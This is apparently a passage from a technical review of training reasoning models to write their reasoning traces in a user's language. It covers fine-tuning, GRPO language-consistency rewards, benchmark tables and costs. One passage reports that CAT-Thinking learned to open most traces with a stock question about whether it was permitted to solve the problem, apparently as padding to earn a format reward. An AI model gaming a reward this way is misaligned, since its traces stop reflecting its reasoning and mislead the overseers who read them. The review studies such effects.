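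A high rate of copying means that the last line of the trace often determines the answer, so checking that line is useful for oversight. But a model that copies whatever number comes last may not have used the earlier steps, which are what an overseer most wants to read.

The Qwen3 models almost never copied the wrong number. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on the test questions and memorized the answers. But when the researchers removed the last third of each trace, the two Qwen3 models lost 72% to 89% of their accuracy, depending on the language. A model that had memorized the answers should have lost much less. The Qwen3 models may instead have detected that the altered number contradicted the earlier steps.

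Removing the last third of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's Telugu traces raised its accuracy from about 18% to 40%. The ends of those traces must often have led the model away from an answer it could already give.

Liu and colleagues cut traces short at many points to see how early the model could give the right answer. On school arithmetic in English, when R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered correctly from a partial trace, the answer had not yet appeared in the text about 70% of the time. In Swahili the share was nearly 80%, though far fewer of the model's early answers were correct. On AIME problems in English, the share was only about a third.

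Some of the early answers on school arithmetic came from memory. When the researchers changed one number in questions that the models had solved without a trace, the models still gave the old answer about 30% of the time, although it was still correct for roughly a tenth of the edited questions. A forced trace on an easy question may therefore partly restate a result the model had already reached. On harder questions, the model needs more of the written reasoning to reach the answer, so a reader who can follow that reasoning has a better chance of seeing where the answer came from.

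## Training the model to reason in the target language

Training changes the model's weights, so it can make the target language more probable even when the prompt is an ordinary question with no request, prefill, mask or probe. In an earlier example, the French opening "Bon" had a logit of 0 and the English "Okay" had a logit of 6, which gave "Bon" a probability of 0.25%. If training changes the logits to 8 for "Bon" and 3 for "Okay", the probability of "Bon" rises to 99.3%.

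Jinnai gives the clearest demonstration with CAT-Thinking, a retrained model that wrote every trace in Japanese even when the instructions were in English. The model it was built from used Japanese in 25% of its traces on one of the five benchmarks with English instructions, and in none on the other four.

### Fine-tuning on example traces

The simplest kind of training needs questions paired with traces in the target language. The model learns to predict each example trace token by token, which means adjusting θ to reduce this loss:

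loss = −Σ ln p_θ(y_t | q, y_1 … y_{t−1})

Here q is the question, y_t is the next token in the example, and the sum is over all the example's tokens. A token that the model gives a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the loss, and one that it gives 50% adds 0.7. The model uses the same weights in every context, so training on a few hundred examples can change its behavior on very different questions.

Qi and colleagues tried this with 100 or 250 examples each in Japanese, Thai and Telugu. The examples were mathematics problems with solutions by the full DeepSeek-R1, translated by GPT-4o mini. The table shows results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with 0, 100 and 250 examples, averaged over questions in 11 languages.

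| Trace language | Benchmark | Traces in that language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | AIME | 41.5% → 76.4% → 65.0% | 14.6% → 4.9% → 9.0% |
| Thai | AIME | 29.1% → 99.6% → 91.9% | 18.6% → 4.6% → 8.0% |
| Telugu | AIME | 15.8% → 99.6% → 100% | 24.3% → 0.2% → 0.8% |
| Japanese | GPQA | 29.2% → 61.6% → 46.8% | 27.4% → 12.1% → 9.3% |
| Thai | GPQA | 25.6% → 98.0% → 82.3% | 27.5% → 9.1% → 11.6% |
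| Telugu | GPQA | 5.4% → 99.2% → 99.8% | 33.5% → 3.0% → 1.6% |
| Japanese | MGSM | 58.6% → 64.8% → 77.9% | 50.7% → 46.4% → 42.9% |
| Thai | MGSM | 71.5% → 97.6% → 98.3% | 47.9% → 36.7% → 45.5% |

After training on a hundred examples, the model reasoned almost entirely in Thai or Telugu, but it solved almost none of the hard problems. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. The model scored 3% in Telugu, so most of its Telugu responses must have ended without a usable answer.

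With 250 Japanese examples, accuracy on AIME partly recovered, from 4.9% to 9.0%. But about 70% of that recovery came from German and Bengali questions, on which the model had largely stopped reasoning in Japanese. On Bengali questions it used Japanese in 1.7% of traces, less than before any training, and its accuracy was 21.1%. On Japanese questions it used Japanese in 98.9% of traces, and its accuracy stayed at 4.4%.

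Qi and colleagues still asked for the language in every prompt, so these results do not show which language the models would reason in without that request. The training may have mainly taught the models to follow the request.

### Forty-five languages at once

A few hundred examples in one language may simply be too few. *Building Multilingual Bridges* describes fine-tuning on a much larger scale. Cohere's researchers started from Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, and mixed three kinds of data in every batch:

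- about two million English reasoning examples, which teach the model to solve problems;
- translated reasoning examples in 44 other languages, mostly fewer than 5,000 per language;
- about 4.9 million ordinary question-and-answer examples in 67 languages, with no reasoning.

The resulting model, Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, wrote more than 93% of its traces in the language of the prompt on each of six benchmarks, which together cover 60 languages. To isolate the effect of the reasoning language on performance, the researchers also trained a second version of the model on the same data with the traces left in English. For comparison with an inference-time method, they prefilled the traces of Qwen3.5-4B, which they describe as trained only on English reasoning. The table shows averages over languages other than English. Each pair of figures gives accuracy, then the share of traces in the prompt's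 language.

| Benchmark | English-reasoning twin, accuracy | L2-Thinker | Qwen3.5-4B with prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder mathematics (PolyMath) | 18.6% | 11.1%, 94.9% | 27.6%, 87.6% |
| Open-ended writing (MIST-OEG) | 85.3 | 85.8, 95.2% | 67.7, 93.3% |
| Following instructions (Marco-Bench-MIF) | 52.8% | 50.7%, 96.8% | 33.8%, 82.3% |
| Physical common sense (GlobalPIQA) | 72.3% | 70.7%, 98.3% | 77.0%, 94.7% |
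| Questions about culture (Macaron-MCQ) | 42.6% | 39.8%, 93.8% | 37.7%, 91.1% |

(The writing scores are a judge model's ratings out of 100.)

Outside hard mathematics, reasoning in the user's language lowered L2-Thinker's scores by at most about 3 points. On PolyMath, which tests hard mathematics, it scored 7.5 points, or 40%, lower than its twin. The researchers had not used reinforcement learning on either model, and they expect it would help most on problems of this kind.

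They conclude that forcing the language is no substitute for training. The prefill lowered Qwen's scores by about 12 points on both PolyMath and writing. But it also raised Qwen's score for following instructions by 10 points, and on four of the six benchmarks Qwen's matching rate was within 4 points of L2-Thinker's. Much of the remaining difference comes from the models rather than the methods. The English-reasoning twin followed instructions far better than Qwen without a prefill (52.8% against 23.8%). Prefilling the twin would have been a fairer test, because it would have compared the two methods on nearly the same model.

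The case for training is stronger in languages with little text online. The researchers sorted languages into four groups by how many web pages exist in them. In the group with the most pages, the prefilled Qwen was slightly more accurate than L2-Thinker (61.5% against 58.8%). In the group with the fewest, which includes Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, Qwen was more than 25 points behind. Its traces also grew longer there, and it often repeated the same text until it ran out of tokens, whereas L2-Thinker used under 2,000 tokens on average.

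### Rewarding the language of the trace

Reinforcement learning does not need example traces in the target language, because the model writes its own and a program scores them. Rewarding only correct answers can cause a model to switch to reasoning in English, so developers add a language-consistency reward.

DeepSeek trained R1 with an extra reward for reasoning in the target language. It calculated the share of words in the reasoning trace that were in that language and added this to the reward for a correct answer. DeepSeek reported that the extra reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but kept it because people find traces in one language easier to read.

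The full form of GRPO's advantage divides the difference from the group's average, described earlier, by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean of r over the group) / (standard deviation of r over the group)

*Budget Alignment* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer, 0.2 for a reasoning trace in the right language and 0.2 for the right format. Suppose a model writes four responses to a French question, all in the right format. Two are correct and two are wrong, and one of each pair has a French trace. The rewards are then 1.4, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.51.

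| Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Correct | 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 | +1.18 |
| English | Correct | 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 | +0.78 |
| French | Wrong | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | −0.78 |
| English | Wrong | 0.2 | −1.18 |

The update makes the correct English trace more probable too, but the two French traces have a combined advantage of +0.4 and the two English ones −0.4, so French becomes more probable overall. In this example, that happens because the model is equally accurate in both languages. If 75% of its English traces led to correct answers and only 25% of its French ones did, English traces would earn 0.95 on average and French ones 0.65, and the model would drift into English despite the language reward.

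This reward favors French only if the accuracy gap is under 20 points. Other published rewards have different thresholds. The next table compares them for correctly formatted responses, and its last column shows when target-language traces earn a higher reward on average.

| Reward | Target language, correct | Target language, wrong | English, correct | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 1 | 0 | 1 | More accurate than English |
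| Small bonus (a baseline for M-Thinker) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Gap under 11 points |
| Chen and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Gap under 20 points |
| Dobler and colleagues | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | At least three-quarters as accurate as English |
| All or nothing (LANG) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Any correct answers at all |
| Strict (M-Thinker) | 1 to 2 | 0 | −1 | Always |

A model that reasons much worse in Swahili than in English may therefore never learn to use Swahili from a small bonus. A strict reward will make it reason in Swahili, but it will then get some questions wrong that it could have answered correctly in English.

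### What a strict reward achieves

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) used the strict reward to train M-Thinker in *Think Natively*. A response gets −1 if its trace or answer is in the wrong language, even if the answer is correct. A correct response in the right language gets 1 plus a score between 0 and 1, which another model assigns based on how closely the response's intermediate results agree with those in M-Thinker's own English solution to the same problem.

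They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. The table shows results on MMATH, a benchmark of 374 problems, averaged over these languages. A response counts as consistent only if the detector finds no other language in its trace or answer.

| Method | Consistent | Accuracy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.3% | 58.6% | 6.9% |
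| Prefill restating the question in the target language | 25.2% | 54.9% | 17.6% |
| Fine-tuning on about 20,000 examples | 14.1% | 54.9% | 10.7% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.0% | 65.9% | 0.0% |
| Small bonus for language | 76.0% | 56.6% | 43.1% |
| M-Thinker, one round | 99.2% | 57.2% | 57.0% |
| M-Thinker, two rounds | 99.4% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

For a user who needs both a readable trace and a correct answer, this is the strongest result favoring training over a prefill on the same starting model. The strict measure probably understates how well the prefill works, because one English sentence can make a long Thai trace fail. Qi and colleagues, who used a different prefill and gave each trace one language label, measured over 90% on AIME for this model.

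After one round of training, M-Thinker was 8.7 points less accurate than a model trained on the same data with a reward for correct answers only. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the gap was 14.4 points. Zhang and colleagues state that M-Thinker almost overcomes the trade-off between language and accuracy, because its joint score is higher than the original model's accuracy. That comparison is less fair, because the original model had no further training in mathematics. Some of the improvement would have been hard to get without a strong judge. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with a 7-billion-parameter judge, the smaller M-Thinker's joint score fell from 35.4% to 31.7%, the same as with no judge.

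Strict rewards have another weakness. If every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This happens often when few responses meet all the conditions. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, tackle the problem by adding the beginning of a worked solution in the target language to the training prompt. Their method, LANG, shortens this hint as training proceeds:

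share of the solution shown at step t = ½ × (1 + cos(πt/T))

The prompt includes the whole solution as a hint at the start of training, half of it at step T/2, and none from step T onward. Hints are often removed sooner for languages in which the model already succeeds. Removing them matters because a model trained with permanent hints earned higher rewards during training than one without, but did worse on the test, where it had no hints.

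On MMATH, LANG raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses that were both correct and in the right language from 6.0% to 28.6%. GRPO with an ordinary language reward reached 26.3%. A plain request in the prompt, with no training, reached 21.1%, about two-thirds of LANG's improvement. The request may have worked so well because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a chat model rather than a reasoning model.

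### What the model must already be able to do

Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes, so Dobler and colleagues applied their language reward only where at least 2.5% of a model's traces were already in the target language. At that rate, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of the eight responses to a question has a trace in that language. The threshold ruled out most languages for the finished Qwen3 models, but not for the versions that had only been pretrained.

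Jinnai's failed attempt, mentioned earlier, is an example of the problem. CAT-Thinking began as Qwen-3-Swallow-8B, a version of Qwen-3-8B with extensive further pretraining on Japanese text. Jinnai trained it in three stages:

1. Fine-tune on mathematics and coding traces translated into Japanese, and stop early so that the model learns the format and language without copying the style too closely.
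2. Run GRPO with separate rewards for the format, a Japanese trace and a correct answer, so that partly successful responses still earn something.
3. Run GRPO with a strict reward that requires precise formatting and a correct answer.

The Swallow model reached 100% Japanese within a few hundred GRPO steps. But when Jinnai put the original Qwen-3-8B through the first two stages, only 3.1% of its traces contained Japanese after 4,000 steps, and the share was the same after 15,000. The initial fine-tuning also mattered. Without it, an average of 58% of batches had no variation in reward, compared with under 7% with it.

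Jinnai concludes that the Japanese pretraining and the language reward were both necessary. That holds for this recipe, but M-Thinker reached 98.7% consistency on Japanese questions without a stage of Japanese pretraining. Its task was easier, because its questions were in Japanese, while CAT-Thinking had to reason in Japanese about English questions. M-Thinker's smaller version also went from 0.25% to 98.2% consistency in Korean, so training can succeed even when the starting rate is very low. That starting rate may understate the model's ability in Korean, because the strict detector may have rejected many traces that were mostly Korean.

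Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by fine-tuning R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 817 reasoning examples before running GRPO on translated versions of MATH500. They describe the project as work in progress. Fine-tuning alone brought language consistency to 99–100% in French and Spanish and to the high 80s or 90s in Japanese, and the reinforcement learning mostly preserved it. Without the fine-tuning, the model sometimes went back to its original reasoning language.

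After both stages, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 4.4% to 17.9% in Japanese and from 22.2% to 27.3% in French. The test has 30 problems, so the model solved about four more in Japanese and one or two more in French. Accuracy fell in Spanish, because the original model had been solving the Spanish problems in English.

Most of their other results use pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten sampled answers is correct. It rose from 76.0% to 98.0% on French college mathematics and from 68.7% to 85.7% on Spanish science questions. But these questions have four options, so ten independent random guesses would include the right one 94% of the time. A model could raise its pass@10 just by varying its answers more, so these gains are weak evidence of better reasoning.

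### A closer look at CAT-Thinking

Jinnai reports that CAT-Thinking was competitive with the English-reasoning models on most English benchmarks but did worse on the Japanese versions of GPQA and PolyMath. This is surprising for a model that reasons in Japanese. Jinnai suspects the cause is the training data, in which most tasks were in English even though the traces were in Japanese.

The comparison may also make CAT-Thinking look better than it is, because the 4,096-token limit is more likely to cut off the other models' output. CAT-Thinking's training penalized it for exceeding that limit. On one biology question that it and Qwen-3-8B both answered correctly, its trace had 1,646 characters and Qwen-3-8B's had 11,963.

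Reasoning in Japanese did not improve judgments about Japanese culture either. On a test of everyday Japanese morality, CAT-Thinking scored 86.7%, compared with 88.3% for the Swallow model. On Jubaku, a test of cultural bias, it scored 85.8%, compared with Swallow's 97.9%. It also scored lower on moral questions written by English speakers and translated into Japanese, so Jinnai attributes the losses to training that concentrated on mathematics, code and logic.

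After this training, 643 of 758 traces (84.8%) opened with a question about whether the model was permitted to solve the problem. This happened on every AIME problem but on only 31% of those in HumanEval, a coding benchmark. The second training stage gave no format reward to traces shorter than ten tokens, and Jinnai hypothesizes that the model learned to open with this question as an easy way to reach that length. The question is more likely to be padding than a sign of caution.

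Jinnai also applied the logit lens described in the previous section to see which layers the training had changed. CAT-Thinking and the Swallow model had similar curves through most layers. They separated only in the last few, where CAT-Thinking moved towards non-English tokens and the Swallow model towards English ones. This suggests that the training mainly changed the output language, adding to changes the Japanese pretraining had already made.

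But the lens analysis covered only the first token of each trace. On GPQA, the benchmark in Jinnai's main chart, 99.6% of CAT-Thinking's traces opened with the question about permission. The result may therefore describe how the model starts that stock sentence, and it doesn't show what happens in the layers once the model is working on the problem.

### Languages outside the training set

A developer who trains a model to reason in French has to consider what it will do with an Italian question. Dobler and colleagues trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on puzzles and mathematics, in one language at a time or in 11 together. On languages they had trained on, the models wrote 94.9% of their traces in the right one. After training in a single language, their traces on questions in other languages divided as follows:

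| Language of the trace | Share |
|---|---|
| The training language | 51.0% |
| The language of the question | 35.0% |
| English | 9.0% |

A model trained on French might well reason in French when asked a question in Italian. Training on 11 languages together largely prevented this, and the models consistently reasoned in the question's language, even in Italian, Korean and Portuguese, which they had not been trained on. Cohere's researchers found the same pattern with fine-tuning. As they increased the number of training languages from one to two and then ten, the models matched the question's language more often in other languages, and accuracy hardly changed.

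Transfer is less dependable between distant languages. The smaller M-Thinker model reached 99% consistency in Spanish and Vietnamese without training on either. In Arabic, it reached 33.3% after one round of training but fell to 11.0% after the second. When the researchers trained it on Japanese alone, it gave no Korean responses that were both correct and consistent.

Dobler and colleagues also trained versions with a reward for reasoning in English, which were on average only 1.3 to 4.1 points more accurate than the versions that reasoned in the question's language. These averages exclude all combinations of model and language where the target language was too rare to train or a reward did not have its intended effect, and those are probably the harder cases. The gap was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French or Chinese. For Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, it was more than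 10 points on easy mathematics in some languages, including Spanish, Thai and Swahili.

### Training for accuracy, and adding a prefill

Training can also use several languages without a target language. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces polyGRPO, in which the model writes five responses to each question, four in randomly chosen languages and one in any language the model chooses. The reward depends only on the answer and the format, so GRPO reinforces whichever languages produced the higher-scoring responses.

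On four benchmarks, polyGRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy from 49.8% to 56.6% across all languages, and from 63.9% to 70.6% in English. GRPO on the same multilingual questions with English-only responses reached 54.2% and 66.8%, so the variety of languages seems to have helped the model find better solutions. However, the training does not guarantee a Thai user a Thai trace, because Wu and colleagues let the model choose its language at test time.

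The user could still add a prefill to a model trained in this way, or to one trained for language consistency, and in principle prefilling and training should work well together. In the earlier formula, f × (1 − s)ⁿ, a prefill mainly raises f, the chance of opening in the target language, while training can also lower s, the risk of switching at each sentence. If training leaves f at 95% and lowers s to 0.01%, a trace of 100 sentences stays in the target language 94% of the time, and a prefill would raise that to 99%.

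Combining training with inference-time control would be most useful for languages outside the training set, where a model trained on one language often picks the wrong language. Dobler and colleagues leave that experiment to future work. LANG's results suggest that relying on the combination during training itself is risky, because a model that is always trained with help can fail without it.

### What training costs

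Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples is cheap by the standards of model development, but it takes more work than adding a prefill. Qi and colleagues report roughly 1,000 GPU hours for training, and the examples also had to be translated. Translation can be expensive because one trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens and a small error in a formula can spoil the rest of the argument. Cohere capped its translated data partly for this reason. A developer who moves to a newer model has to repeat the training, and a customer with only API access to a closed model usually cannot do it at all.

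Changing the weights can also damage abilities unrelated to the language of the trace. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Chen and colleagues' model dropped from 70.1% to 46.6% pass@10 on French medical questions and from 75.9% to 58.3% on Japanese ones. Averaging the weights of the original model with those of three fine-tuned ones brought the scores to about 76% and 70%. Dobler and colleagues found that training in one language sometimes caused severe losses in other languages on tasks outside the training data, even as other scores rose, so a developer who tested only the trained language would miss the damage.

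When Cohere's researchers tested open-ended writing, M-Thinker scored 30.0 out of 100 and L2-Thinker scored 85.8. They attribute M-Thinker's low score to its narrow training on mathematics. But they did not report a score for the distilled model it started from, which was also built for reasoning and may already have written poorly. To guard against forgetting, Cohere included 4.9 million ordinary examples in its own training mix, and few developers could assemble that many for a single language.

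Training also does not remove all language mixing. In L2-Thinker, between 2% and 6% of traces on average are still in the wrong language. A trace counts as a match if it is mostly in the right language, so these figures would not include short switches to English within a Hindi trace. Magistral-Small is a 24-billion-parameter model that the French company Mistral trained with a language-consistency reward. It matched the prompt's language in 72% of traces for the languages with the most web text and in 5% for those with the least.

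The permanence of training is a drawback for some users. An English-speaking developer who installs CAT-Thinking gets Japanese traces for English questions and cannot restore the old behavior by deleting a line from the prompt. The developer would have to request English, try an English prefill or go back to the original weights.
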